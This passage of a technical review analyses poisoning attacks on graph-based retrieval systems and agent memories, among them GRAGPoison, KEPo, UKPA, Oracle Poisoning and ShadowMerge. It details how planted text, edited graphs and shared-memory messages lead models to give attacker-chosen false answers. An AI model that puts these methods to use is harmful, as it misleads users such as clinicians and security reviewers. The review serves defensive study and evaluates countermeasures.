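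Membership would be harder to infer from names than from images, because a scan usually identifies one examination of one patient, while the Keller in a graph may not be the Keller the attacker has in mind. The attacker could receive a correct "yes" about the name and still draw the wrong conclusion about the person.

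## Experiments that plant false text before the graph is built

The attacker in the poisoning experiments below can add or edit source documents, such as a referral letter in the hospital's clinical notes, but can't change the finished graph.

### A text attack loses strength in a graph

Zou and colleagues designed the PoisonedRAG attack for plain text stores. It plants passages with two parts. The first closely resembles the expected question, so the retriever returns the passage, and the second supports the attacker's false answer. Xu and colleagues cite a 97 per cent success rate on one question set, with five planted passages per question.

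In January 2025, Liang and colleagues compared the attack's success rate on plain RAG and Microsoft GraphRAG. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining several facts, the rate was 88.4 per cent on plain RAG and 57.6 per cent on GraphRAG. On cyber-security questions, it was 97.4 per cent on plain RAG and 68.4 per cent on GraphRAG.

They propose two causes. First, the extracting model keeps only the planted passage's entities and relations, so wording added just to match the question may disappear. A false claim can also end up in the same merged description as the true one. Second, retrieval tends to select well-connected entities, and a false entity that appears in a few planted passages has few links.

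Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, add that the planted claims tend to form small communities with little connection to the rest of the graph. When they repeated the comparison on MuSiQue, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 84.2 per cent of questions with plain RAG and 53.6 per cent with a graph system's local search, close to the earlier result. With global search, the figure was only 6.3 per cent. A few planted sentences seldom dominate the community summaries that global search uses.

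### One false relation behind several answers

A graph also gives the attacker a new opportunity, because many questions can depend on the same relation. Liang and colleagues designed GRAGPoison to exploit these shared relations. They illustrate the attack with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

Suppose an attacker wants wrong answers to five questions:

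1. How can a company block the technique Stuxnet uses to run its code?
2. How can it detect that technique?
3. Which other malware uses the same technique?
4. Which company makes the controllers Stuxnet attacked?
5. How should operators protect those controllers?

The attacker can't see the graph, so a language model first infers which relations the system probably needs for each question.

| Inferred relation | Questions that depend on it |
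|---|---|
| Stuxnet – uses – DLL injection | 1, 2, 3 |
| Stuxnet – attacks – Siemens controllers | 4, 5 |
| Process monitoring – detects – DLL injection | 2 |
| Network separation – protects – Siemens controllers | 5 |

The attacker then looks for the smallest set of relations that affects every question, which is the set cover problem. A simple method is to repeatedly pick the relation that affects the most remaining questions. Here the first pick affects three questions and the second affects the other two, so two false relations are enough for all five. PoisonedRAG would need separate passages for each question.

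For the first pick, the attacker plants text claiming that Stuxnet uses another technique, such as keylogging. This competing relation can lead the system from Stuxnet to keylogging, where it finds genuine advice on blocking keyloggers. Most of the answer is true, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

A single competing relation may not displace the real one, so the attacker plants more text that repeats the false relation to raise its weight. The attacker can also link the false technique to more entities to improve its ranking. A language model turns the claims into a coherent narrative, which looks less suspicious than a list of false statements.

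Liang and colleagues report success rates of up to 98 per cent, using less than 68 per cent of the poisoning text that earlier attacks needed. However, when they tested the attack with parts removed, they assumed that the attacker knew the graph. These tests can show how the parts work together under favourable conditions, but a real outsider would also have to guess the right relations.

One of their comparisons is also hard to interpret, because PoisonedRAG's success rates for producing a specific wrong answer are identical to its rates for producing any wrong answer. Every wrong answer may have been the intended one, or the table may contain an error.

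Chen and colleagues tested GRAGPoison independently, rebuilding the attack from its description because the code wasn't public. They used nano-GraphRAG, a simplified open-source version of Microsoft GraphRAG, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer supported the attacker's false claim without contradicting it. The table gives GRAGPoison's success rates as percentages.

| System | Older fiction | Cancer guidelines | MuSiQue |
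|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 80.6 | 69.9 | 87.9 |
| nano-GraphRAG, local search | 52.4 | 28.7 | 80.2 |
| nano-GraphRAG, global search | 12.9 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| LightRAG, local search | 41.4 | 29.7 | 76.3 |
| LightRAG, global search | 38.4 | 21.9 | 50.3 |

The attack still works well on MuSiQue with local search, but much less well on the cancer guidelines. MuSiQue questions have short factual answers that depend on a chain of relations, which suits GRAGPoison. Many questions about the guidelines have long answers, and changing one link may not change them. The rebuilt attack may also be weaker than the original. It used one planted text per question, so the comparison doesn't test GRAGPoison's main advantage, that one text can affect several questions.

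### Editing a few words

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, August 2025) proposed two attacks that edit existing documents instead of adding new ones. The first, TKPA, is designed to control the answer to one question. The second, UKPA, damages the graph so that many answers go wrong.

TKPA starts by choosing an entity in the question and looking for a community where a small edit would have a large effect. It scores every community that contains the entity:

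V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D is the entity's degree centrality, which depends on how many links it has in the community. C is its betweenness centrality, which measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two other entities. L is the length of the community's summary.

In the toy hospital store, suppose Keller is in a small community with sarcoidosis and prednisone. She is linked to both, so D = 1. They are also linked to each other, so the shortest path between them doesn't pass through her and C = 0. In a larger community of all six entities, she is linked to three of the other five, so D = 0.6. She lies on the shortest path for six of the ten pairs of other entities, so C = 0.6. If the summaries are 100 and 300 words long, the scores are 2/4.62 = 0.43 and 2.56/5.71 = 0.45, using natural logarithms. The attack would select the larger community, although its summary is three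 times as long, because the logarithm greatly reduces the effect of length.

The attack then narrows its search to chunks of text about the entity and its direct neighbours. It ranks these chunks by the importance of their entities in the graph, their similarity to the question and their emotional tone. A language model rewrites the highest-ranked chunks, subtly changing their facts or tone.

Wen and colleagues tested the attack on Microsoft GraphRAG with *The Little Prince* and Wikipedia's articles on the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Japan's asset price bubble. It produced the intended answers for 93.1 per cent of questions on *The Little Prince*, 89.5 per cent on the financial crisis and 91.2 per cent on the bubble, while PoisonedRAG achieved between 68.9 and 71.5 per cent. Their attack succeeded on 55.8 per cent of questions when it rewrote only the top chunk, 81.3 per cent when it rewrote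 two and 91.2 per cent when it rewrote three. Rewriting more chunks brought little further gain.

The choice of weights for the ranking mattered less. Equal weights gave 89.8 per cent, compared with 91.2 for weights that favoured graph structure. Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 to 5 percentage points, and a difference of 1.4 points is too small to show that structure should have more weight than the other two signals. Ranking by structure alone gave 65.3 per cent.

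The amount of editing is also unclear. For *The Little Prince*, Wen and colleagues emphasise a change of 48 words out of 94,496, but 48 is the minimum and the average was 155. The figure of 94,496 is probably a count of characters, since the book has fewer than 20,000 words in English. If the edits were counted in words, 155 of them would be closer to 1 per cent of the book than to the reported 0.164 per cent. For the financial crisis article, the average edit was 325 words, or 0.8 per cent of the reported total.

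The attacker in TKPA and UKPA supposedly has no access to the graph, yet needs it to calculate the scores for communities and chunks. An attacker could build a similar graph from a public document with the same software, but it wouldn't match exactly if the target used a different model or combined the document with private ones. Chen and colleagues left TKPA and UKPA out of their comparison because they considered database access necessary for these attacks.

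### Breaking the links between mentions

UKPA doesn't need a copy of the graph. It exploits coreference, the use of different expressions, such as "Keller", "she" and "the patient", for the same person. Suppose a note introduces Keller and then records that she takes prednisone. If an attacker replaces "she" with a vague phrase, the sentence still reads naturally, but the extracting model may no longer connect the drug to Keller. The relation is then either missing from the graph or attached to a new, unnamed entity.

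In this attack, a language model proposes several small rewrites of each chunk. The attack extracts entities and relations before and after each rewrite, and gives priority to rewrites that change the extracted structure most while keeping the text similar. Wen and colleagues edited 32 or 60 words per document, rebuilt the graphs and measured accuracy on ordinary questions. Microsoft GraphRAG's accuracy fell from 95 to 50 per cent, and LightRAG's fell from 90 to 45.

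All these accuracies are multiples of five, which would fit a test of 20 questions. If so, Microsoft GraphRAG went from 19 correct answers to 10, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy after the attack is about 30 to 70 per cent. The fall is large enough to be convincing, but its exact size is uncertain.

The measured damage to the graph is harder to attribute to the attack. After the attack changed 60 words in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, Microsoft GraphRAG's graph kept only 27.7 per cent of its original 379 relations, though the total rose slightly, to 390. A language model can name entities and describe relations differently each time it reads a text, so some of the original relations would probably have been lost without any edits. Wen and colleagues don't report how much two graphs built from the unchanged article would differ.

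Their accuracy test partly checks for this problem. They also replaced words with synonyms, which required rebuilding the graph too, and accuracy fell only to 85 per cent on both systems. Rebuilding alone is therefore unlikely to explain a fall to 50 per cent.

### Presenting a falsehood as the latest development

A model has reason to reject a false claim that contradicts everything else in the store. KEPo, which Chen and colleagues released in March 2026, avoids a direct contradiction by presenting the system's current answer as once correct but now outdated. The attacker first asks the system the target question to learn that answer. A language model then writes a short history that starts with background, states the current answer, describes growing doubts about it, and ends with the false answer as the newest finding.

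In a medical example, genuine guidelines list MRI and colonoscopy among the ways to diagnose rectal cancer. The planted text calls these standard practice but claims that an invented 2024 report found PET scans and genetic profiling superior. Because the text mentions the same disease and tests as the guidelines, its entities join existing parts of the graph. The report's date could then lead a model that favors recent information to choose the false answer.

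Chen and colleagues explain the advantage with conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text Y is after a text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to Y, and |Y| is the length of Y in tokens. Suppose a direct false claim has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each. Its perplexity is 10. If the attacker puts a 10-token transition before the claim, with a probability of 0.25 per token, and the transition makes the claim's tokens almost certain to follow, the combined probability is about 0.25¹⁰ over 20 tokens, which gives a perplexity of about 2.

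Part of this reduction comes from averaging over a longer text. The argument also depends on the transition making the false claim nearly certain, which the derivation doesn't establish. Graph systems don't normally rank entities by perplexity, so lower perplexity wouldn't directly improve retrieval. The experiments are better evidence for the attack than the derivation is. The table gives average success rates over three datasets, in per cent. CorruptRAG is a refinement of PoisonedRAG, and HippoRAG 2 is a graph-based system designed as long-term memory.

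| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| nano-GraphRAG, local search | 40.1 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| nano-GraphRAG, global search | 10.7 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 65.3 |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 61.7 |

All four attacks succeed about equally often against plain RAG. KEPo does better than the others only when the system builds a graph, and even then not always. On MuSiQue with nano-GraphRAG's global search, KEPo succeeded on 10.3 per cent of questions, slightly fewer than CorruptRAG.

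The results for global search may not apply to Microsoft GraphRAG. Nano-GraphRAG ranks communities and passes only the best matches to the model, whereas Microsoft's version reads the community reports in batches and discards unhelpful partial answers. A poisoned report that nano-GraphRAG would drop could reach the model in Microsoft's version, though it would compete with many more genuine reports.

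KEPo seldom pushes the true information out of the search results. On the cancer guidelines with LightRAG's local search, the planted text was the top result for 4.9 per cent of questions and in the top ten for 69.1 per cent, and the attack succeeded on 57.4 per cent. Assuming the attack can succeed only when the planted text is in the top ten, the model gave the false answer about 83 per cent of the time when the text ranked that high. This supports the idea that the story of a changing consensus leads the model to give the false answer even when genuine evidence is present.

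Removing the story also weakened the attack. On the fiction dataset with LightRAG's local search, success fell from 63.3 to 46.5 per cent without the transition to the false claim, and to 36.6 per cent when the researchers also removed the transition from the background. PoisonedRAG's success rate in the same setting was 36.8 per cent. But removing these parts also shortened the text, and in a separate test, success rose with length up to roughly 100 words. Replacing the story with neutral text of equal length would have shown how much of the fall was due to its content.

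KEPo can also link several planted texts on similar topics so that they support each other. This raised average success by about one percentage point on nano-GraphRAG and two on LightRAG. Linking too many texts reduced the benefit, because the texts had less in common.

*LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) describes logical attacks on graph-based RAG that also work through the source text. Xu and colleagues group it with GRAGPoison, TKPA and UKPA as attacks that manipulate a graph's evidence or the reasoning over it.

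### Defences against poisoned source text

Methods that look for strange wording hardly affect these attacks. Chen and colleagues tested three defences on nano-GraphRAG's global search: rewriting the user's question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out suspicious passages, such as those containing commands. On the fiction dataset, KEPo's success rate was 41.6 per cent without a defence and between 41.0 and 41.5 per cent with one. It isn't surprising that the last two methods failed, because they are meant for hidden instructions and KEPo's text contains none.

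Wen and colleagues tried to detect the edited chunks directly. A perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, had an F1 score of 0.07 for TKPA and 0.04 for UKPA. A language model that classified chunks as clean or poisoned did slightly better, at 0.13 and 0.11. It found only 12 per cent of the chunks that TKPA had edited, and most of the chunks it flagged were clean.

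Another detection method tested on UKPA compared the meaning of each edited chunk with that of the original, and it had an F1 of 0.07. This method requires a copy of the original text. An operator who has one can compare the two versions word by word and find every edit, including those that barely change the meaning. That comparison wouldn't distinguish a malicious edit from a routine correction, but 60 changed words are few enough for a person to review.

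Information about a text's origin seems more useful than its style. When Liang and colleagues added trust scores for sources, GRAGPoison's success rate fell from 89.2 to 45.7 per cent. They also tested rewriting the question and having the model draw on its own knowledge, but assumed in those tests that the attacker knew the graph. The results therefore don't show how well these methods would protect against an outsider.

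Trust scores help only when the attacker uses an untrusted source. TKPA and UKPA edit documents that the operator already trusts, so the altered text would inherit a high score. In a graph, the operator also has to decide how to score a description that combines several documents. If a reliable clinical guideline and a forged letter both mention prednisone, the merged description may contain claims from each, so a single score would be misleading.

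Xu and colleagues found only four studies that mainly defend the store, compared with 42 attacks that begin there. Two of the four trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible. Tracing would be harder with Microsoft GraphRAG, because the model may have read only a community report. The operator would have to record which documents contributed to each description and report, then rebuild the affected ones after removing the false text.

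A simpler check, which Chen and colleagues didn't test, might catch KEPo's invented report. Before accepting a document that claims to overturn existing medical advice, the system could verify that the cited report exists and supports the claim. Checking the title alone wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could cite a real report inaccurately.

### Errors that were there before the attack

The main success rate in Liang and colleagues' experiments is untargeted, so it includes questions the system would have got wrong without an attack. They don't appear to report the error rate on their target questions before the attack.

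If A is the error rate after the attack and e is the rate before it, the share of previously correct answers that the attack spoiled is:

(A − e) / (1 − e)

This assumes that the planted text never corrects an answer that was wrong before. The table applies the formula to three of the published success rates, as if any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. The error rates before the attack are hypothetical.

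| Error rate before the attack | PoisonedRAG on Microsoft GraphRAG, MuSiQue (57.6%) | GRAGPoison, no defence (89.2%) | GRAGPoison with trust scores (45.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.9% | 88.0% | 39.7% |
| 20% | 47.0% | 86.5% | 32.1% |
| 30% | 39.4% | 84.6% | 22.4% |
| 40% | 29.3% | 82.0% | 9.5% |

The correction hardly changes the result for a very successful attack but changes it a lot for a weak or blocked one. The trust scores may therefore have worked far better than the remaining attack success rate of 45.7 per cent suggests.

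Errors that the systems already made before the attack are unlikely to explain why PoisonedRAG was less effective against graph systems. After the attack, plain RAG answered 11.6 per cent of the MuSiQue questions correctly and Microsoft GraphRAG answered 42.4 per cent. If the attack had spoiled the same share of correct answers on both, plain RAG's accuracy beforehand would have been only 27 per cent of GraphRAG's. On the cyber-security questions, it would have been only 8 per cent of GraphRAG's.

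A targeted success rate avoids most of this problem, because an ordinary mistake seldom matches the attacker's chosen answer. But a system may be easier to mislead on questions it was already getting wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated the success rate using only questions the system had answered correctly before the attack. For KEPo on the fiction dataset with nano-GraphRAG's local search, this reduced the rate from 70.3 to 59.2 per cent.

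Together, these two rates put an upper limit on the system's original accuracy. If it had answered a share c of the questions correctly, the attack's overall success rate could be at most 0.592c + (1 − c), even if the attack succeeded on every question the system had been getting wrong. For this to reach 0.703, c can't be higher than about 0.73. The system was therefore wrong on at least 27 per cent of the questions before anyone poisoned it, and an untargeted measure would have counted those errors as successes for the attack.

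Wen and colleagues measured accuracy before the attack, which makes it easier to correct UKPA's results for errors the systems already made. The error rate rose from 5 to 50 per cent in Microsoft GraphRAG and from 10 to 55 per cent in LightRAG, so the attack spoiled about 47 per cent and 50 per cent of their correct answers, respectively. These figures are a fair measure of damage, but they don't show that UKPA can make a system give an answer the attacker chooses.

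### Getting text into the corpus

Chen and colleagues assume that the system collects documents from public websites where an attacker can publish, such as Wikipedia and arXiv, a repository of research papers. This is plausible for a research assistant that regularly searches the web, but much less so for a hospital that builds its graph from its own records. An attacker there would need a forged letter, a compromised account or help from an employee.

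Even on public sites, the false text has to stay in place until the system collects it. Volunteers may reverse a Wikipedia edit within minutes, and many people watch busy articles such as the one on the Russo-Ukrainian War. An attacker might succeed more easily with an obscure article or a new website. Operators would probably get a well-known book from a publisher or library, so changing one reader's copy would have no effect.

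Writing the false text is easy. KEPo needed an average of 695 tokens and 39 seconds per question. A fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, wrote texts that succeeded on 60.5 per cent of the fiction questions with LightRAG's local search, compared with 63.3 per cent for GPT-4o. The attacker doesn't seem to need the exact wording of the user's question, because rewriting the questions barely reduced success.

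The size of the corpus could matter more. Wen and colleagues built each graph from a single document, which makes a few altered passages more prominent than they would be among thousands of documents. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results of attacks on global search to the small amount of planted text compared with the original data, which suggests that these attacks would weaken further as the corpus grows. Local search might remain vulnerable on subjects that only a few documents discuss, so a rare disease could be an easier target than a common one.

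A private graph also makes it harder for an attacker to connect the false text to the right entity. Because Microsoft GraphRAG matches names exactly, a forged letter about "K. Keller" could leave the entry for "Keller" unchanged. An attacker with a user account could first run an extraction attack to learn the exact names and relations, then write the letter to match. These poisoning experiments didn't test combining the two attacks.

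## Experiments that change the graph, its index or an agent's memory

Researchers have also tested attacks on a finished graph, giving the attacker different levels of access. Some attackers can only add relations, others can alter the index that guides retrieval, and others can create, change or delete anything in the graph. One attack needs no editing rights because the system saves what users tell it.

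### Completing a false path

In July 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who can read a curated graph and add triples to it, but can't delete or change existing ones. The new triples use only entities and relations already in the graph, so no unfamiliar name reveals the attack.

One question asks which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post. The graph links Bachelet to Chile, her nationality, and Chile to Spanish. For the attack, GPT-4 first generates five plausible wrong answers: Portuguese, Italian, French, German and Dutch. A smaller model trained on the graph then generates chains of relations that might answer the question, such as "nationality" followed by "official language". The attacker follows the genuine links in a chain up to the last step, here reaching Chile, and adds a false link from Chile to Portuguese. If the graph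 has no suitable entity at that point, the attacker picks one at random and adds both the link to it and the link from it to the wrong answer.

The attacker adds up to four triples for each wrong answer, or 20 per question. Zhao and colleagues inserted them into a separate extract of Freebase for each question. The extracts averaged about 4,200 triples, so the additions made up roughly 0.5 per cent. After the attack, the system answered the Bachelet question with Italian, German, French and Spanish, in that order.

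The experiments covered RoG and GCR, which retrieve paths, and G-Retriever and SubgraphRAG, which retrieve subgraphs. The table shows the results in per cent for WebQSP, a set of 1,628 questions.

| System | F1 before / after | At least one correct answer, before / after | Attacker's answer listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 / 38.1 | 85.9 / 75.6 | 42.8 |
| GCR | 71.1 / 63.9 | 89.8 / 85.8 | 14.4 |
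| G-Retriever | 52.4 / 46.3 | 72.4 / 67.4 | 15.0 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 / 50.2 | 80.3 / 76.0 | 18.9 |

Under attack, RoG usually still gave the correct answer but added wrong ones. Its precision fell from 74.0 to 34.2 per cent, while its recall fell only from 76.1 to 63.9 per cent. Zhao and colleagues say that the attack corrupted about 81 per cent of the questions RoG had answered correctly, based on a fall in exact matches from 45.8 to 8.9 per cent. But one extra wrong answer is enough to prevent an exact match. The accuracy of RoG's first answer fell from 79.6 to 48.5 per cent, which is still a large loss for a user who reads only that answer.

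RoG may have done worst because the attacker generated the chains of relations with the same model that RoG uses to plan its searches. Zhao and colleagues still consider this a black-box attack because the attacker never observes the running system. A real attacker would have to guess which model the target uses, so the smaller losses of the other three systems may be more typical.

### Retrieved but not always believed

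Zhao and colleagues also measured separately how often RoG and SubgraphRAG retrieved false triples and how often they used them in their answers. The retriever returned at least one false triple for more than 90 per cent of the attacked questions, but the language model was misled less often. On CWQ, a set of more complex questions, SubgraphRAG gave an attacker's answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved one. When it gave false answers, they usually made up a large part of its reply.

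Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models reject some false triples because these contradict what the models learned in training. This could protect an answer about the languages of Chile, but not one about Keller's medication, because no model was trained on that information.

As with KEPo, some of the attack's successes were on questions the system would have got wrong anyway. On CWQ, the attacker's answer came first in 43.2 per cent of RoG's replies, but the share of questions with a correct first answer fell by only 17 percentage points, from 56.9 to 40.0 per cent. Unless the attack also corrected some wrong answers, at least 26 of those 43 points come from questions RoG got wrong without the attack.

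### Changing what guides the search

Besides entities and relations, Microsoft GraphRAG's index stores community reports, and HippoRAG 2's index stores scores that help it rank what it finds. In *Hop-Decayed Influence*, Park, Le and Cooper (2026) attacked these reports and scores after each system had built its graph. Their attacker can write to the index and knows a representative set of users' questions, but can't read the source documents or rerun the indexing.

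The attack looks for entities that affect many questions at once. For each question, every seed of the search gets 1 point, an entity one link away gets 0.5, an entity two links away gets 0.25, and so on. Entities more than four links away get nothing. With d(s, v) for the number of links between seed s and entity v, the total is:

influence(v) = Σ 0.5^d(s, v), summed over all seeds of all questions

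Suppose the users of the toy hospital store ask one question about Keller and one about Lind. Dr Osei is one link from both patients and scores 0.5 for each question, or 1 in total, although neither question mentions the doctor. Keller scores 1 for the question about Keller and 0.25 for the one about Lind, or 1.25 in total. If Dr Osei had 200 patients and users asked one question about each patient, the doctor would score 100 and each patient 50.75, so the attacker would start with the doctor.

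The attacker then changes the entities with the highest scores. One method writes false associations into their summaries, and another links them to unrelated entities to misdirect the search. The third lowers the stored scores of important entities and raises those of average ones. The table shows the most successful method for each system and question set, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. An attack succeeds if the system gives a wrong answer to a question it previously answered correctly.

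| System and questions | Best method | Changed / total structures | Share changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Scores | 49 / 311,419 | 0.016% | 94.44% |
| HippoRAG 2, HotpotQA | Links | 330 / 440,020 | 0.075% | 88.24% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, HotpotQA | Links | 300 / 6,328 | 4.74% | 91.69% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Links | 450 / 9,328 | 4.82% | 88.17% |

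The percentages for HippoRAG 2 are very small partly because its index is large. On HotpotQA, the attack made more changes to HippoRAG 2 than to Microsoft GraphRAG, but they were a much smaller share of the total. Only the score changes were few in number, at 49.

The success rates also need confirmation. Park and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from each set but don't state how many they used to calculate each rate. The 94.44 per cent would fit 17 successes out of 18, and another result on the same data, 88.89 per cent, would fit 16 out of 18, although larger multiples of 18 are possible. They also report that each change to HippoRAG 2 on HotpotQA affected 5.8 questions. Over 330 changes, that comes to 1,914 questions, more than the 1,000 sampled, so the count must include some questions more than once or contain an error. Finally, they give two different figures for the share of structures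 changed to reach 91.69 per cent on Microsoft GraphRAG, 4.74 per cent in one part of the paper and 0.1 per cent in another.

Park and colleagues say their attack differs from earlier ones because it changes how the system moves through the graph, not the graph's content. This is clearly true of changes to scores. But in three of the four settings, the best method added links between entities. A language model that reads such a link could take it for a fact, so these attacks are closer to inserting false triples than Park and colleagues suggest.

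### Agents that look things up in a false graph

Some companies keep a graph of their own software, whose nodes include functions and packages and whose links show which function calls which. AI agents can query such a graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) attacked a production graph of this kind with about 42 million nodes. Their attacker can create, alter and delete nodes and links, but does not change the agent, its instructions or the tool.

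In the main scenario, a user asked whether a program was protected against SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. Before the poisoning, the agent found no check on the input and said it couldn't confirm one. The researchers then added three nodes, including one for a nonexistent function that supposedly cleans the input. The agent followed the false chain of calls and concluded that the program appeared to be protected. In other scenarios, the poisoning led the agent to recommend a fake software package or made it seem that a company was collecting security records. Five scenarios together needed only 19 new nodes, which the researchers later removed, and a sixth changed only the properties of an existing node.

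A comparison of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used a tool that always returned the false chain. Each model had 30 trials. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. This count includes six replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the raters had first classified as mixed. If those six were not counted as acceptances, Sonnet 4.6's rate would be 80 per cent. A repeat with a real poisoned database gave almost the same results.

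This nearly complete trust depended on the question, which in the main test called for a yes or no. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general security analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false claim in 3.3 per cent of trials, GPT-5-mini in 6.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55.2 per cent. The false data also had to be plausible. The same three models never trusted a function with a suspicious name and seldom recommended obviously unsafe code.

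GPT-5.1 never accepted the false chain when it was in the user's message, but always accepted it when a tool returned it. A safety test that pastes false records into a prompt could therefore miss the problem.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues didn't test how people would respond to the same records. An agent with only one source has little reason to reject a plausible entry in that source, and a human reviewer might accept the entry too. The result of 269 out of 269 mainly shows how completely the agent's answer depends on the graph.

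### One ordinary message

Some agents use a graph to store what they learn from conversations. In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one user of a shared memory could mislead another with one ordinary message. The attacker can't see or edit the graph, but can guess what another user will ask and find the correct answer in public sources.

Suppose the hospital's agent remembers "Keller – takes – prednisone", and an attacker mentions in a message that Keller is on ibuprofen. The false claim has to pass through three steps:

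1. The memory system extracts a relation between Keller and ibuprofen.
2. It recognises Keller as an existing entity and converts "is on" to its usual relation type, "takes".
3. When a doctor later asks what Keller takes, it retrieves both relations.

The memory system keeps both the false relation and the true one. They share an entity and a relation type, but the system has no rule for choosing between them, so it passes both to the language model. In this example, the model might not treat them as conflicting, because a patient can take two drugs. In a medical example from Luo and colleagues, the two relations directly contradict each other, because nitric oxide is crucial to certain effects of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in one and not crucial in the other.

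The attacker prepares the message using public data and separate models that imitate the memory system. These help the attacker choose an entity that the expected question will retrieve, a relation type that the system will treat as equivalent to the true one, and natural wording. In a smaller test, using a simpler method for any one of these choices reduced the success rate from 91.3 per cent to between 54.0 and 56.7 per cent.

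The main test ran on Mem0, a widely used memory framework, with GPT-5.5 extracting relations and answering questions. The test included 565 target questions about medical research, shopping and the use of software tools. The attack produced the attacker's chosen answer in 93.8 per cent of cases, averaged over the three subjects. The best earlier attack, a version of GRAGPoison adapted to ordinary messages, did so in 43.5 per cent. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 97.3 per cent with the attack and 98.4 per cent without it. In a smaller test on Graphiti, another memory system, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of tool-use questions.

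Mem0 stored and merged the false relation in 95.8 per cent of cases and retrieved it in 94.8 per cent. Assuming the attack could succeed only when Mem0 retrieved the false relation, the model gave the attacker's answer after about 99 per cent of those retrievals. SubgraphRAG gave the attacker's answer after only about half of such retrievals on CWQ. One possible reason for the difference is that Mem0 ranked the false relation first in 91.6 per cent of retrievals.

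The design of the test may also have helped the attacker. Each memory held 20 interactions about other subjects, one genuine interaction about the target entity and then the attacker's message. Increasing the unrelated interactions to 40 left the success rate at 90.0 per cent, but the extra interactions added no evidence for the true answer. A memory in which ten nurses had recorded Keller's prednisone would be a harder target. Luo and colleagues also turned off the separate text memory, which might have contradicted the false relation.

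The 93.8 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 94.44 per cent for HippoRAG 2, because Luo and colleagues required one particular wrong answer, while Park and colleagues counted any wrong answer to a question the system had previously got right. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that results for attacks on graphs generally can't be compared directly, since each attack has its own test system and definition of success.

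### Has an attacker with write access already won?

Showing that a system gives a wrong answer after someone edits its graph may reveal little, since anyone who can edit a hospital's graph could simply change Keller's diagnosis. This objection is strongest against Park and colleagues' attack, which requires an insider or an intruder with access to the database, an assumption they acknowledge may not hold in every deployment. Their experiment is more useful as evidence that changes to a few central entities can spread to many answers.

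The objection is weaker when many people may edit the graph. Wikidata accepts edits from the public, so an attacker can add a false triple without breaking in. Volunteers might remove it before a system used it. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by changing prepared extracts.

Inside a company, more people may be able to write to the graph than anyone intended. In the system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked, the agents' tools shared a database session that didn't enforce individual permissions, so any authenticated session could write to the graph. An employee could therefore influence a security decision about code they had no right to edit. Changing the software itself would have required a review and recorded who made the change. The same conditions were still present when the researchers checked the system again later.

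The objection doesn't apply to ShadowMerge, because anyone who can talk to the agent can trigger a write by its memory system. But the attack needs a memory that several users share. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes keeping memories on the user's own computer, where no remote agent can write without the user's action. This would block a stranger's message, but an agent could still read a false claim on a website and save it as a trusted memory.

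The objection largely holds for direct edits if a hospital keeps its graph private and enforces individual permissions. Forged documents or a shared agent memory would pose a greater risk to such a hospital.

### Checks on access, origin and integrity

The simplest defence against direct edits is to give agents read-only access. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend doing this first because it often takes only one change to the database connection and works with any model. Read-only access doesn't stop an attacker who corrupts the data before import or has an administrator's account, and it can't protect a memory that has to save new information.

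Showing the agent an earlier version of the graph helped it notice a new function. But when the attacker had changed the properties of an existing function, the models still trusted the result in 96.6 to 100 per cent of trials, because software properties often change for legitimate reasons.

Telling the models to verify the data had no measurable effect. Asking them to review their answer critically made them doubt clean data as well as poisoned data, and GPT-5-mini rejected 96.7 per cent of each. Asking whether an attacker had invented one particular function worked in 96.7 to 100 per cent of trials when the data came from a tool, but the person asking would already have to suspect that function.

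Giving agents a second source helped more. When they could also search the source code, which showed that the function didn't exist, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer accepted the graph's claim in any trial, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight. These were small tests with an unusually clear contradiction. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary errors in graphs. Its system returns to the source text when the graph's evidence isn't sufficient. The system's F1 scores stayed nearly stable as the researchers added more false triples, while other systems' scores fell. However, an attacker who chose the triples carefully might make the false evidence look sufficient.

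Defences that worked on the text did little. Two of them missed more than 99 per cent of Park and colleagues' changes, but neither could be expected to detect an altered score or link. Luo and colleagues had a model rephrase the attacker's message before the memory system stored it, and the attack's average success rate was still 91.3 per cent. The rephrased message usually kept the same entity, relation and false value.

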